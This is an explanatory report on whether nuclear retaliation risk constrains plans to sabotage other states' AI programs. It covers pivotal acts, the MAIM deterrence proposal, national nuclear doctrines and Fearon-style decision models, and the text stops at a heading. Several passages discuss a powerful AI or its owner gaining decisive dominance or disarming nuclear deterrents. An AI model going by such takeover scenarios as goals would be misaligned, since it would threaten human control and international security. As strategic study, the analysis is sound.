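# Nuclear retaliation risk as a constraint on disabling state AI programs

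## Why do nuclear weapons matter to plans for stopping AI programs?

Some proposals for preventing dangerous AI call for a state, or the developer of a very capable AI, to sabotage or destroy other states' AI programs. These proposals mainly concern superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Several of the states that might be attacked have nuclear weapons, which an attack on their data centers would leave intact.

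Suppose a government concludes that a rival is a few months from building a superintelligence, and it stops the training by disabling the rival's largest data centers. The rival still has its missiles, submarines and chain of command, and its leaders may feel they have just lost the country's most important project. They could protest, attack the other government's data centers, start a conventional war or use a nuclear weapon. Whether the attack was worth making depends a good deal on their response, which the attacker has to guess beforehand.

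In October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit three of Yandex's six Russian data centers in less than a week, as Antoniuk (2026) reported in *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*. One of the sites reportedly housed two of the company's three supercomputers for training AI models. The case is a weak test of nuclear risk, since the two countries were already at war and Yandex is far behind the leading AI developers, but it does illustrate how incomplete such an attack can be. Four days after Fortune published *This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race* (2026), Yandex announced that all three supercomputers had survived, that it had moved them to safer places and that they would go back to training language models, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026).

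### What there is to attack

A frontier AI program builds the most capable models of its day. It needs many thousands of specialized chips, data centers to hold them, a great deal of electricity and cooling, and researchers and engineers who know how to make a training run work. Training produces a file of model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) says that leading AI companies spend the vast majority of their money on computing, far more than on researchers or data. The research group Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chip production is even more concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI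 Index Report 2026*.

Large data centers are also hard to protect. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that nobody can currently defend an above-ground site against hypersonic missiles. They estimate that burying a site would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal insiders could still compromise it.

Some parts of an AI program survive an attack better than others. Buildings and power connections are the easiest to hit. Chips can outlast the building, as Yandex's apparently did, and a state that loses them may not be able to buy more. China would struggle to replace them if it had to rely on its own industry. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026. Model weights are data, so a copy kept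 elsewhere is as good as the original, and the staff keep what they know. A single attack on data centers therefore probably delays a program rather than ending it. To keep the program stopped, the attacker has to strike again or maintain a credible threat to do so, and each round gives the other side another occasion to retaliate.

### Pivotal acts and mutual sabotage

Two kinds of plan raise the risk of nuclear retaliation. The older is the pivotal act, a term from *Pivotal act*, an entry on Arbital, a now-archived reference site about AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend). A fuller version of the entry on the forum LessWrong defines pivotal acts as actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later", and reports that by late 2021 researchers used the phrase for good events that drastically change the situation. The entry illustrates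 this with a deck of cards in which the aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for catastrophic. Raising the share of aces that are red from 10% to 90% would be pivotal, but dealing the deck 1% slower would not.

That definition doesn't require an attack. In one of the entry's examples, an AI scans fifty human researchers and runs them as software at 10,000 times normal speed, so that they have time to solve the alignment problem. From here on, "pivotal act" has a narrower meaning, for which the nuclear question does arise. It is a single action, usually carried out with a powerful AI, that prevents anyone else from building a catastrophic AI for a long time. The standard example is "burn all GPUs", which are the chips developers use to train their models. Some people who want humanity to change course dislike the idea. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* argues instead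 for many acts by many people and institutions, which would require more coordination but might involve less extreme risk-taking.

The other plan is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, which Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in March 2025. Under MAIM, states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. The reasoning is that if a rival builds a superintelligence, it will either lose control of it, which endangers every state, or keep control and be able to dominate the others. Other states therefore have reason to intervene before the project is finished, and a government that knows this has reason not to start. The proposed interventions escalate from espionage through covert sabotage and open cyberattack to physical strikes on data centers and then to wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes the default situation between the AI powers,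 but other analysts dispute this.

The name MAIM plays on mutual assured destruction, the condition in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other no matter which strikes first. MAIM adds another shared vulnerability to that condition and, as Hendrycks and colleagues note, does not replace it. A state that climbs their escalation ladder therefore faces an opponent whose nuclear weapons still work.

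The plans expose an attacker to nuclear risk in different ways. A pivotal act happens once, and one party decides on it for everybody. MAIM is a standing threat between several parties, and if it works they seldom carry it out. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) see danger in both. They rate the risk of war "high" in a world of mutual sabotage threats, and also in one where the United States races to establish unilateral control over AI development everywhere. They rate it "mid" under continued private development with light regulation, and "low" under an internationally agreed halt. These ratings are the judgments of two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors the halt, so they are better evidence of what worries specialists than of actual probabilities.

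### Deterrence and the second strike

Deterrence means dissuading an adversary from doing something by making the likely harm, or the uncertainty, look greater than the gain. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described nuclear deterrence in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises on careers. Lalwani explained that it rests mainly on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. If enough of the victim's weapons would survive to do unacceptable damage in return, striking first is suicidal, however much larger the attacker's arsenal is.

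Nuclear weapons can let a weaker state hold off a stronger one. Winter-Levy pointed out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and that American conventional forces are far superior, yet the United States has limited leverage over Russia on issues Russia cares about enough. Once both sides have secure nuclear forces, contests between them depend less on relative power and more on which side will accept greater risk. Pressure on matters such as territorial integrity or the survival of the regime becomes very dangerous. Nobody has established whether a government would consider its AI program that important. A leader who believed that whichever state finishes first will rule the rest might, while one who saw AI as one industry among many presumably would not.

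States keep their weapons safe from a first strike in several ways:

- Silos are hardened underground launch tubes. They stay in one place, so an enemy can learn where they are, but it then has to destroy each of them.
- Mobile launchers and bombers rely on movement. The launchers are large trucks that carry missiles by road and can hide between moves.
- Submarines rely on concealment in a very large and noisy ocean, and analysts generally regard them as the hardest of the three to eliminate.

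The United States has silos, bombers and submarines but, unlike Russia and China, no road-mobile missiles. Winter-Levy attributes this to how the public would react to them. Britain relies on submarines alone for now, though *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) reports that the country plans to give some aircraft a nuclear role again from the early 2030s.

A state can retaliate with its surviving nuclear weapons only if it can order their use. Nuclear command and control is the set of sensors, communications and people through which a state detects an attack and gives that order. An enemy who disabled it could prevent retaliation without destroying any missiles. A government that finds someone interfering with these systems may therefore suspect that a disarming attack has begun, whatever the intruder's purpose.

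Leaders who keep missiles in silos face pressure to fire early. If they learn that missiles are on the way, they can wait and perhaps lose the silos, or fire before the missiles land, which is called launch on warning. Launch on warning leaves very little time to decide and depends on the sensors being right about what is coming. Kristensen and Korda estimate that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads are on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. China stores most of its warheads apart from its missiles but is developing an early-warning system. A high state of alert makes launch on warning possible but does not show that a leader would order it.

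### The nine nuclear-armed states and their AI programs

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. In late 2026 only the United States and China have AI programs at or near the frontier. The writer Dror Poleg, using Epoch AI's database of notable models up to August 2026, finds that these two countries account for nearly all the estimated computing used to train frontier models.

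The United States is ahead in AI. Epoch AI reports that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government testing body, similarly found that one Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind. CAISI (2026) estimated each model's ability and each question's difficulty from which questions each model answered correctly. DeepSeek's model scored 800 and the strongest American one 1,260. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, so the American model's odds were roughly 12 times better. DeepSeek's own choice of tests implied a gap of about two months, but CAISI committed to its tests in advance and included some that no developer had seen, so its estimate is probably better.

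The American lead over China in AI may have narrowed. The Beijing startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and the model ranked third in the world shortly afterwards, according to the Associated Press story *As the world debates the risks of AI* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026). In the same story, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University called the American lead "narrow and fragile". The lead looks wider in hacking, the skill that matters most to sabotage. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed the model significantly below the newest frontier systems.

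The gap in hardware is wider. The United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance in May 2025 and China had 15%, according to another Epoch AI estimate. But China's effort is spread across more developers. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three American frontier companies and dozens of strong Chinese ones, any of which might carry on if an attack disabled the leader.

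The other seven are far behind. Epoch AI describes France's share of AI supercomputing as marginal, and Russia's best-known training machines are the three that Yandex had to move. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company. Nuclear strength and AI strength therefore match poorly. Russia and the United States together hold about 83% of the world's usable warheads, by Kristensen and Korda's estimate, but Russia has little frontier AI to attack. Under MAIM, this makes the United States and China the most likely pair to fight. But a pivotal act that reached every advanced chip in the world would affect all nine nuclear states at once, including some with no part in the race.

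### Three options for an attacker

A state's nuclear threshold is the point at which it would use nuclear weapons, which may differ from the threshold it declares. An attacker planning to disable a nuclear-armed state's AI program can try to stay below that point, accept some risk of crossing it, or disable the state's nuclear forces as well.

The lower rungs of MAIM are meant to stay below the threshold for nuclear retaliation. If a training run fails for reasons that look like ordinary bugs, the target may see no attack to retaliate against. But the attacker doesn't set the threshold and can only estimate it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also raises the possibility that rivals could not do sufficient damage to a particularly worrying project through cyberattacks or sabotage. An attacker in that position would have to give up or use more violent means.

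Someone who thinks an uncontrolled superintelligence would probably kill everybody may deliberately accept a small chance of nuclear war to avoid a large chance of extinction. Hendrycks and colleagues expect some leaders to reason this way about physical strikes on data centers, although they think such strikes are likely unnecessary. The comparison is complicated because holding back carries nuclear risk too. *Against racing to AGI* argues that a regime of mutual sabotage and an unrestrained race would both raise the danger of nuclear escalation, and leaves open which is worse. An attacker would need some estimate of the danger in each case.

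The last option is to remove the means of retaliation. Lalwani described three ways to do this in the interview with 80,000 Hours: destroy the whole arsenal in one strike, disable command and control so that nobody can order a launch, or build missile defenses good enough to make the threat of retaliation empty. The first is an extreme form of counterforce strike, an attack aimed at an opponent's nuclear forces rather than its cities. Any of the three would have to work almost perfectly, because one surviving submarine could ruin the attacker. No state can do this to a major nuclear power today, so the option depends on what a much more capable AI could invent and how quickly its owner could build it. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance," which would let a state overpower its rivals in most ways while their deterrents still held, from a "strategic monopoly," which would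 overturn the nuclear balance itself.

Some doubt that anyone can say much about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear deterrent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) compares such speculation to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them, and holds that the real question is whether humans would still be in control. This is a problem for anyone who favors disarming, because the attacker would first have to build and keep control of an AI at least as powerful as the ones it wants to stop others from building.

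## Do declared nuclear doctrines cover an attack on AI infrastructure?

Russia's stated conditions for nuclear use and the policy statements in the last two American nuclear posture reviews don't mention AI systems or data centers. Both are still broad enough to cover some attacks on AI infrastructure, particularly one that shut down a whole country's computing or reached the networks that control its nuclear forces. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, which on paper rules out a nuclear response to any of these attacks, but it is uncertain whether China would keep that promise.

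### Russia

Vladimir Putin approved Russia's current doctrine on November 19, 2024. The official English version is the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024). Russia may use nuclear weapons under five conditions:

- It receives reliable information that someone has launched ballistic missiles at Russia or its allies.
- An enemy uses nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction against Russia, its allies, or Russian forces and facilities abroad.
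- An enemy acts against critical state or military infrastructure whose loss would disrupt retaliation by Russia's nuclear forces.
- An enemy attacks Russia or Belarus with conventional weapons and creates a "critical threat" to their sovereignty or territorial integrity.
- It receives reliable information about a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or hypersonic weapons, and these cross the Russian border.

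The infrastructure condition applies only where losing the site would disrupt nuclear retaliation, so a commercial data center that trains language models is not covered unless the nuclear forces also depend on it. The condition does not specify a type of weapon, so either a cyberattack or a missile strike could meet it.

Russia has loosened its condition for using nuclear weapons in response to a conventional attack. From 2010 such an attack had to threaten "the very existence of a state", according to PISM's *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine*, an analysis from a Polish foreign policy institute. The doctrine now requires only a "critical threat" to sovereignty, which gives the government more room to decide that an attack qualifies. Losing most of the country's computing capacity might qualify, though losing a few data centers would not obviously do so.

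The condition on massed air attack is probably the most awkward for an attacker. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Updates Nuclear Doctrine Lowering Threshold for Use of Nuclear Weapons* lists it as new in 2024, and the Carnegie Endowment (2024) connects it to Putin's long-standing fear of a strike that kills the Russian leadership. It depends on what crosses the border and in what numbers, regardless of the target. A large salvo at a single well-defended data center could therefore meet the condition before Russian officers knew what the missiles would hit.

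All five conditions permit nuclear use without requiring it.

### The United States

The Nuclear Posture Review, an occasional Pentagon document, explains when the United States would use nuclear weapons. The *2018 Nuclear Posture Review*, issued by the first Trump administration, said the country would consider nuclear use only in "extreme circumstances", when vital American or allied interests were at stake. These circumstances could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". Such attacks include, but are not limited to, attacks on the civilian population or infrastructure, on nuclear forces, on their command and control, and on the systems that detect an incoming attack.

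A large data center is easy to describe as civilian infrastructure, so under the 2018 wording the dispute would be over whether the attack was significant enough. The attacker would not need explosives. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Posture Review Calls for Changes to Nuclear Arsenal* read the policy as covering a debilitating cyberattack, or one that badly damaged infrastructure such as the power grid.

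The Biden administration's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* dropped the list of examples but kept the phrase "extreme circumstances". It says the "fundamental role" of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack, but leaves "a narrow range of contingencies" in which they might deter other attacks that have "strategic effect". The administration considered promising never to use nuclear weapons first but decided against it because competitors were developing non-nuclear weapons that could inflict "strategic-level damage".

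Bugos (2022), in *Biden's Nuclear Posture Straddles Obama, Trump Policies*, calls the 2022 policy narrower than the 2018 one. The Federation of American Scientists' *The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review* points out that "strategic" attacks still include non-nuclear ones. Both are right. The Pentagon named kinds of target in 2018, but in 2022 it described only how severe the result would have to be. This difference matters most for small attacks. An attacker who destroyed one commercial data center would have somewhat more reason to feel safe under the 2022 wording, but one who shut down computing across the country would have little reason to feel safe under either version.

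"Strategic effect" could also stretch to cover a ruined training run, though the Pentagon's drafters presumably didn't have this in mind in 2022, since they finished about a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Most of the harm from losing a run would come later. If American officials believed that the delay would let China build a superintelligence first, they could call this strategic-level damage even if the attack had caused no deaths or blackouts. The review neither confirms nor excludes that reading.

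Both reviews include a promise not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that comply with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The promise would not protect China or Russia. It also applies to states, so it leaves open how the United States would treat a private company that carried out a pivotal act.

As of late 2026 the Pentagon has not published a newer posture review, but it is working on a new nuclear strategy, which it first announced in March. NBC News reported on August 5 that the strategy is expected to put less weight on damage limitation, which the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) describes as a massive attack meant to destroy as many of an enemy's nuclear forces as possible. The strategy is also expected to put more weight on shorter-range, lower-yield tactical weapons for a regional war with Russia or China.

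*DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang, 2026) reports that Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, and Adm. Richard Correll, who commands American strategic nuclear forces, confirmed that declaratory policy (what the government says publicly about nuclear use) would not change. It remains a little unclear whether the current administration prefers the 2018 or the 2022 wording. The ambiguity makes limited difference to an attacker because both versions, as Liang notes, leave open nuclear first use in response to a non-nuclear strategic attack.

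More tactical weapons might make a president more willing to answer a non-nuclear attack with a small nuclear one. Correll argued that these weapons would make adversaries less likely to consider using their own, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants 'expanding options' for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026). Liang found little indication of whether the Pentagon wants them to start a nuclear exchange or to respond to one. The latest evidence points weakly toward responding. In September testimony that Klippenstein (2026) published in *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button*, Colby described the new options as a way to deter or respond to "a nuclear contingency".

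### China

China has promised since its first nuclear test, in 1964, that it will not be the first to use nuclear weapons at any time or under any circumstances. Taken literally, this pledge rules out a nuclear response to an attack that uses only conventional weapons or malware, however much damage the attack does.

The main dispute over China's no-first-use pledge is whether it would still apply after a conventional attack on China's nuclear forces. Some Chinese strategists have argued that such an attack would be equivalent to nuclear first use, since China would lose the missiles either way. Others reply that making this exception would greatly weaken the pledge. The government has not published such an exception. It may see some advantage in leaving foreign planners unsure, although it could not say so without weakening the pledge.

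The Pentagon has been skeptical of China's no-first-use pledge for years. In its annual reports on the Chinese military, it has judged that China would probably consider using nuclear weapons if a non-nuclear attack threatened the survival of its nuclear forces or their command and control, or had strategic effects close to those of a nuclear strike. It also warned in the 2022 posture review that a larger arsenal could let China adopt "limited nuclear first use" in future. These are an adversary's estimates and may partly reflect worst-case planning, but an American official deciding whether to attack Chinese AI infrastructure would rely on estimates like these.

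### The other six nuclear states

The thresholds of the remaining states matter mainly for a pivotal act that disabled advanced chips everywhere.

Britain would consider using nuclear weapons only in extreme circumstances of self-defense, including defending its NATO allies, and is deliberately vague about what those circumstances are. France reserves its weapons for defending its "vital interests", which its presidents decline to define in full. Either government could decide that a national shutdown of computing qualifies.

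India has a no-first-use policy with an exception for chemical and biological attacks, which would not cover an attack on computing alone. Pakistan makes no such promise. The best-known account of its thresholds for nuclear use comes from an interview that Khalid Kidwai, the general who then ran its nuclear planning staff, gave to two Italian physicists, published in 2002. He listed the loss of a large part of Pakistan's territory or armed forces, economic strangulation and domestic destabilization. A long computing outage could plausibly cause the last two.

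North Korea has the broadest published conditions for nuclear use. A 2022 law allows it to use nuclear weapons if an attack, nuclear or not, on its leadership, nuclear command or important strategic assets has happened or appears imminent. The law also provides for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command system. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons and has published no threshold for using them, though analysts generally assume it would do so only as a last resort.

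### Four attacks tested against the texts

The table covers four ways an attacker might try to stop a rival's AI program: a covert cyber operation to ruin a training run, a missile strike on one commercial data center, a shutdown of most computing across the country, and a shutdown that also disables networks used for nuclear command. Its entries are interpretations of the text of declared doctrines, not estimates of what a leader would do.

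| Attack | Russia | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage of a training run | No condition fits | Almost certainly too small | Pledge rules out nuclear use |
| Missile strike on one commercial data center | Fits if the missiles are ballistic; otherwise only if the launch counts as "massive" | Counts as infrastructure, but probably too small | Pledge rules out nuclear use |
| Nationwide computing shutdown | Arguable | Fits the 2018 wording well and the 2022 wording plausibly | Pledge rules out nuclear use, but the Pentagon doubts it would hold |
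| Shutdown that also disables nuclear command networks | Fits | Fits | Pledge rules out nuclear use, but this is the most disputed case |

The covert operation is the easiest case to classify, because a failed training run threatens no territory, kills nobody and does not affect nuclear forces. US doctrine could cover it only if falling behind in AI counted as strategic damage in itself, and a president would have to argue this while admitting that the visible loss was a few months of work.

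Whether Russia's doctrine covers the missile strike depends more on the type and number of missiles than on the data center. Any number of ballistic missiles would meet Russia's first condition. Two or three cruise missiles would probably meet none of the conditions, but a hundred fired at the same building might, because Russia would have to interpret the launch while they were in the air.

The nationwide shutdown is the hardest case. Hospitals, banks and power companies all need computers, so it could do far more harm than ending an AI program. Russia's doctrine has a gap here because its condition on threats to sovereignty refers to "conventional weapons", and the Russian government would have to decide whether malware is one. It could avoid that question by finding that the shutdown had also disrupted its nuclear forces, which might well be true. The American wording has no such gap.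 An attack that disabled only specialized AI chips and left ordinary computing intact would be easier to defend as limited under either country's policy, though the government under attack might not see it that way at the time.

The Russian and American texts agree closely on attacks that reach nuclear command networks. Russia's infrastructure condition describes such an attack almost word for word, and the Pentagon explicitly listed command and control in 2018. Neither text mentions the attacker's intentions, so it would make no difference that the attacker meant to stop an AI program or did not know the nuclear forces were using the network.

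### Why states keep their thresholds vague

Strategists call it calculated ambiguity when a government makes clear that some non-nuclear attacks could lead to nuclear use, but not exactly which ones. The usual argument for it is that an adversary who knew the precise line could safely do anything short of it. The Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, makes this argument and notes that Russia's leaders alone will decide what counts as a "massive" launch and which targets matter. The Pentagon wrote in 2018 that it would "retain some ambiguity" about when it might respond with nuclear weapons, and in 2022 that its policy complicates an adversary's calculations.

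A vague doctrine also makes it easier for a government not to retaliate. A leader who has promised to answer a particular attack with nuclear weapons, and then doesn't, looks weak.

The disadvantage is that an adversary may guess wrong, which seems especially likely with AI. Governments have had decades to argue about what an attack on a submarine or a radar station means, but they have no comparable history with training runs. Some of the silence about AI is also probably not deliberate and just reflects when officials wrote the texts. An attacker could easily misread that silence as permission.

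### The November 2026 declaration

Xi Jinping, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, and issued a joint statement reaffirming that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They also agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua released the full text as the *China-Russia-US Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), and the White House released the American version as the *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026).

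The declaration's sentence on nuclear war dates from 1985, when Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed on it. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council repeated it in January 2022, about seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine and began making nuclear threats. The sentence doesn't commit any government to a threshold for using nuclear weapons, and a government can believe that a nuclear war would be a catastrophe and still threaten one to deter an attack. The declaration's other points concern UN reform, fuel supplies and international courts, and none of them deals with AI.

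The dialogue might be more useful. The three governments could use it to discuss whether they regard attacks on data centers as strategic, or to agree to stay out of each other's nuclear command networks. The declaration includes no agenda or date, so it is too early to count on either outcome.

### How far declarations predict behavior

Public doctrine can make a state look more restrained than it is. The Soviet Union promised in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first, but Warsaw Pact documents that became public after the Cold War included plans for early nuclear use. This is the main historical reason to doubt no-first-use pledges, although China has done more to back up its pledge than the Soviet Union did, for instance by storing most of its warheads apart from its missiles.

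Doctrine can also make a state look readier to use nuclear weapons than it is. Starchak (2024), in *Is Russia's Nuclear Doctrine Worth the Paper It's Written On?*, argues that Russia's real red lines are visible only on the battlefield. Ukraine's drone attacks on Yandex in October 2026 fit that view, since Russia lost data centers and did not respond with nuclear weapons. The evidence is limited, because the drones may not have amounted to a "massive" launch, and Russia was free to refrain even if they did.

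Declarations are probably a better guide to which attacks are most dangerous than to how likely a nuclear response is. Russia and the United States have both singled out interference with nuclear forces and their command systems, and the same kind of attack puts the most strain on China's no-first-use pledge. An attacker can reasonably infer that such an attack is the most dangerous kind, but not that other attacks are safe. Whether a leader would carry out the threat depends on the stakes and the alternatives at the time. The instructions that governments give their nuclear commanders, and the war plans based on them, would reveal more, but they are secret. Colby has confirmed that the Pentagon will not publish its current review either.

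## Why would a leader answer with nuclear weapons, or refrain?

Even where doctrine permits nuclear use, a leader has to choose it. After an attack on an AI program, that choice depends mostly on what the leader thinks the attack is meant to achieve. If the country has lost only some data centers and a few months of work, it would lose far more by retaliating with nuclear weapons than it could recover. If the leader expects the attacker to use its lead in AI to take control of the country, the losses from retaliating and from holding back are much closer.

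### Six possible responses

A government that has just lost most of its AI program could:

- Absorb the loss, repair what it can and perhaps say nothing in public. This is easiest after covert sabotage, when few outsiders know that anything happened.
- Reply in kind, by sabotaging or bombing the attacker's data centers.
- Reply with conventional weapons against other targets, such as ships or military bases.
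- Signal with nuclear forces, for instance by raising their alert level or holding a test, without firing at anyone.
- Use one or a few nuclear weapons, perhaps over a remote area or against a military target, to frighten the attacker into stopping.
- Launch a full strike on the attacker's forces or cities.

It can also start with a mild response and move up later. This favors starting low, since nobody can take back a nuclear strike.

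The obvious reply, striking the attacker's own AI program, works much better against some attackers than others. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller points out that a state losing the AI race might be quite willing to sacrifice its own program to destroy a better one. An attacker in the lead has more to lose from such an exchange. But the United States currently leads, and Mueller notes that its AI industry is large enough that crippling it with physical attacks would take more than a few small strikes. A country without the conventional forces for a larger campaign has few choices between doing very little and using nuclear weapons.

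Mueller is also certain that some attacks are too small, subtle or ambiguous to carry much risk of a nuclear response. Nobody knows in advance where that threshold lies, probably not even the government under attack.

### The case for restraint

In *Really?*, a 2018 commentary responding to a leaked draft of that year's Nuclear Posture Review, Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment argues against nuclear retaliation for a cyberattack.

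Perkovich's main argument is that nuclear retaliation would do the retaliating country more harm than the original attack. In December 2015 Russian hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for up to six hours. If they had blacked out the whole country for weeks, and Ukraine had had nuclear weapons, Perkovich thinks no sane person in Washington would have advised Ukraine to use them, because Russia would have fired back and left Ukraine far worse off than the blackout did. The same reasoning applies to an American president facing Russia or China, and even more strongly to attacks on data centers that only train AI models, since losing them would probably kill fewer people than weeks without power.

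Perkovich also argues that the United States should want to keep wars from going nuclear because its conventional and cyber forces are superior, and that threatening nuclear use over a cyberattack would encourage others to lower their own nuclear thresholds. This argument applies only to the stronger side, since a government that expects to lose a conventional war may want its opponent to think its nuclear threshold is low. Finally, Perkovich argues that the laws of war require military action to be necessary and proportionate, which a nuclear reply to a cyberattack could hardly be. That is a good reason for a leader to refrain, but it is probably a weaker guide to what a frightened leader would do.

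A leader might also refrain because the attacked country still has its nuclear deterrent, which can hold off a much stronger rival. James Fearon, a political scientist who also contributed to Kreps and colleagues, expects this to remain true even if the rival develops AI far beyond the human level. If that is right, a country that loses its AI program may become poorer and weaker than its rival but should still be able to resist conquest. Its leader could save the nuclear threat for a demand that endangered the country.

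### Why the victim may not trust the attacker

In comparing losses, Perkovich assumes that most of the loss is immediate damage. An attack on an AI program may be different, because the attacker's own program might keep running and make the attacker much stronger. The attacker could say that it only wants to prevent a dangerous superintelligence, and promise to respect the victim's independence and share the benefits of AI. But the victim has to ask what would make the attacker keep its word once it had become that strong.

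Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Two states may both prefer a deal to a war, but one of them will later have a reason to break the deal and nobody will be able to stop it. The standard account is Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. In one of its models, a state is about to grow stronger than its rival and cannot bind itself to keep its future demands modest. The weakening rival does better to fight now if

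δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where p₁ is the rising state's chance of winning a war now, p₂ is its chance after it has grown stronger, c is what war costs the weakening state, and δ (between 0 and 1) is how much that state values the next period compared with the present one. Fighting becomes more attractive as the expected shift in power grows and as the cost of war falls. It also becomes more attractive to a government that cares a lot about the future.

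In Fearon's model, the weakening state fights because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. It doesn't have to expect an invasion, and neither side has to be greedy or misunderstand the other. One of the examples is Finland, which in 1939 refused to give the Soviet Union tiny islands near Leningrad. The Finns were reluctant largely because they thought Stalin would use the improved position to demand more, and both countries ended up in a destructive war they had wanted to avoid.

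*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on LessWrong, applies this reasoning to superintelligence. International agreements hold partly because other countries can punish whoever breaks them. A country with a decisive advantage over all others would have little to fear from punishment, so it would keep its earlier promises only out of goodwill. The essay estimates a more than 50% chance that a country that develops superintelligence alone would gain such an advantage. The essay uses this argument to explain why a state might attack a rival's AI program. But the attack can create the same problem for the victim, which is now weaker and has to trust an attacker that may soon be unstoppable.

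Fearon's formula may not apply well to nuclear war, because it comes from a model in which the winner of a war settles the dispute for good, and it is hard to see what winning a full nuclear exchange would mean. The historical evidence is also mixed. Fear of Russia's growing power made German leaders more willing to risk war in 1914, but Fearon doubts that this fear alone caused the war.

An attacker could try to make its promises more credible. Fearon notes that a rising state can sometimes avoid a war by giving up part of its new strength, which here might mean sharing its AI or limiting its own program. The LessWrong essay suggests much better lie detection, or an AI that would refuse to help its owner dominate other countries. No government today is likely to stake its survival on either.

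### A simple model of the decision

A leader who compares costs and benefits would use nuclear weapons only if

s × r × S > N

where:

- s is the chance that the attack is a prelude to subjugation
- r is the share of that danger that a nuclear reply would remove
- S is the loss if subjugation happens
- N is the expected cost of the reply, including whatever the attacker does next.

As an illustration, suppose the loss from subjugation is S = 100 and a nuclear reply would remove half the danger (r = 0.5). The benefit of replying then can't exceed 50, even if subjugation is otherwise certain, so an expected loss of N = 60 from nuclear use rules it out. With N = 20, a nuclear reply passes the test once the leader thinks the chance of subjugation is above 0.4.

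The expected loss, N, depends heavily on which nuclear option the leader is considering. Suppose all-out nuclear war would be ten times as bad as subjugation, a loss of 1,000. A full strike that would almost certainly start such a war has an N close to 1,000 and never passes the test. A single nuclear explosion with a 2% chance of leading to all-out war has an N of about 20, leaving aside its direct losses. Leaders who consider subjugation as bad as nuclear war would accept much higher risks.

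The value of r is probably lower than it first appears. Nuclear weapons would destroy the attacker's data centers, but conventional missiles might too, and copies of the model weights could survive either. So r should count only the danger that a nuclear reply would remove beyond what the best conventional reply would. If conventional strikes would remove 40% of the danger and nuclear strikes 50%, the extra benefit of a nuclear reply is at most 10, which is below even the lower cost of 20. The value of r is higher for a country that can't reach the attacker's data centers with conventional weapons, or that hopes to frighten the attacker into stopping altogether.

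The formula also omits the option of waiting, which the victim usually has. Waiting is attractive if its nuclear forces will still work next year, because by then it will know more about the attacker's intentions. But a leader who expects the attacker's AI to find a way to neutralize those forces within months may conclude that the nuclear threat is more useful now than it will be later. Fearon thinks a disarming strike on a well-prepared nuclear state is unlikely to become reliable even with very advanced AI. That would be a good reason to stay calm, but the leader may not believe it.

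For this reason, Mueller emphasizes beliefs over actual capabilities. The claim that whoever builds superintelligence first will rule the world raises the victim's estimate of s, whether or not it is true. Mueller advises a government leading the race not to oversell what AI can do militarily, but acknowledges that companies have strong incentives to oversell it because that attracts investment.

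The attacker's conduct could also raise or lower s. Stopping its own AI program at the same time would be some evidence that it isn't trying to dominate anyone. Racing ahead while the victim's program is still disabled, or following the attack with political demands, would be evidence that it is.

### Raising the risk without ordering a full strike

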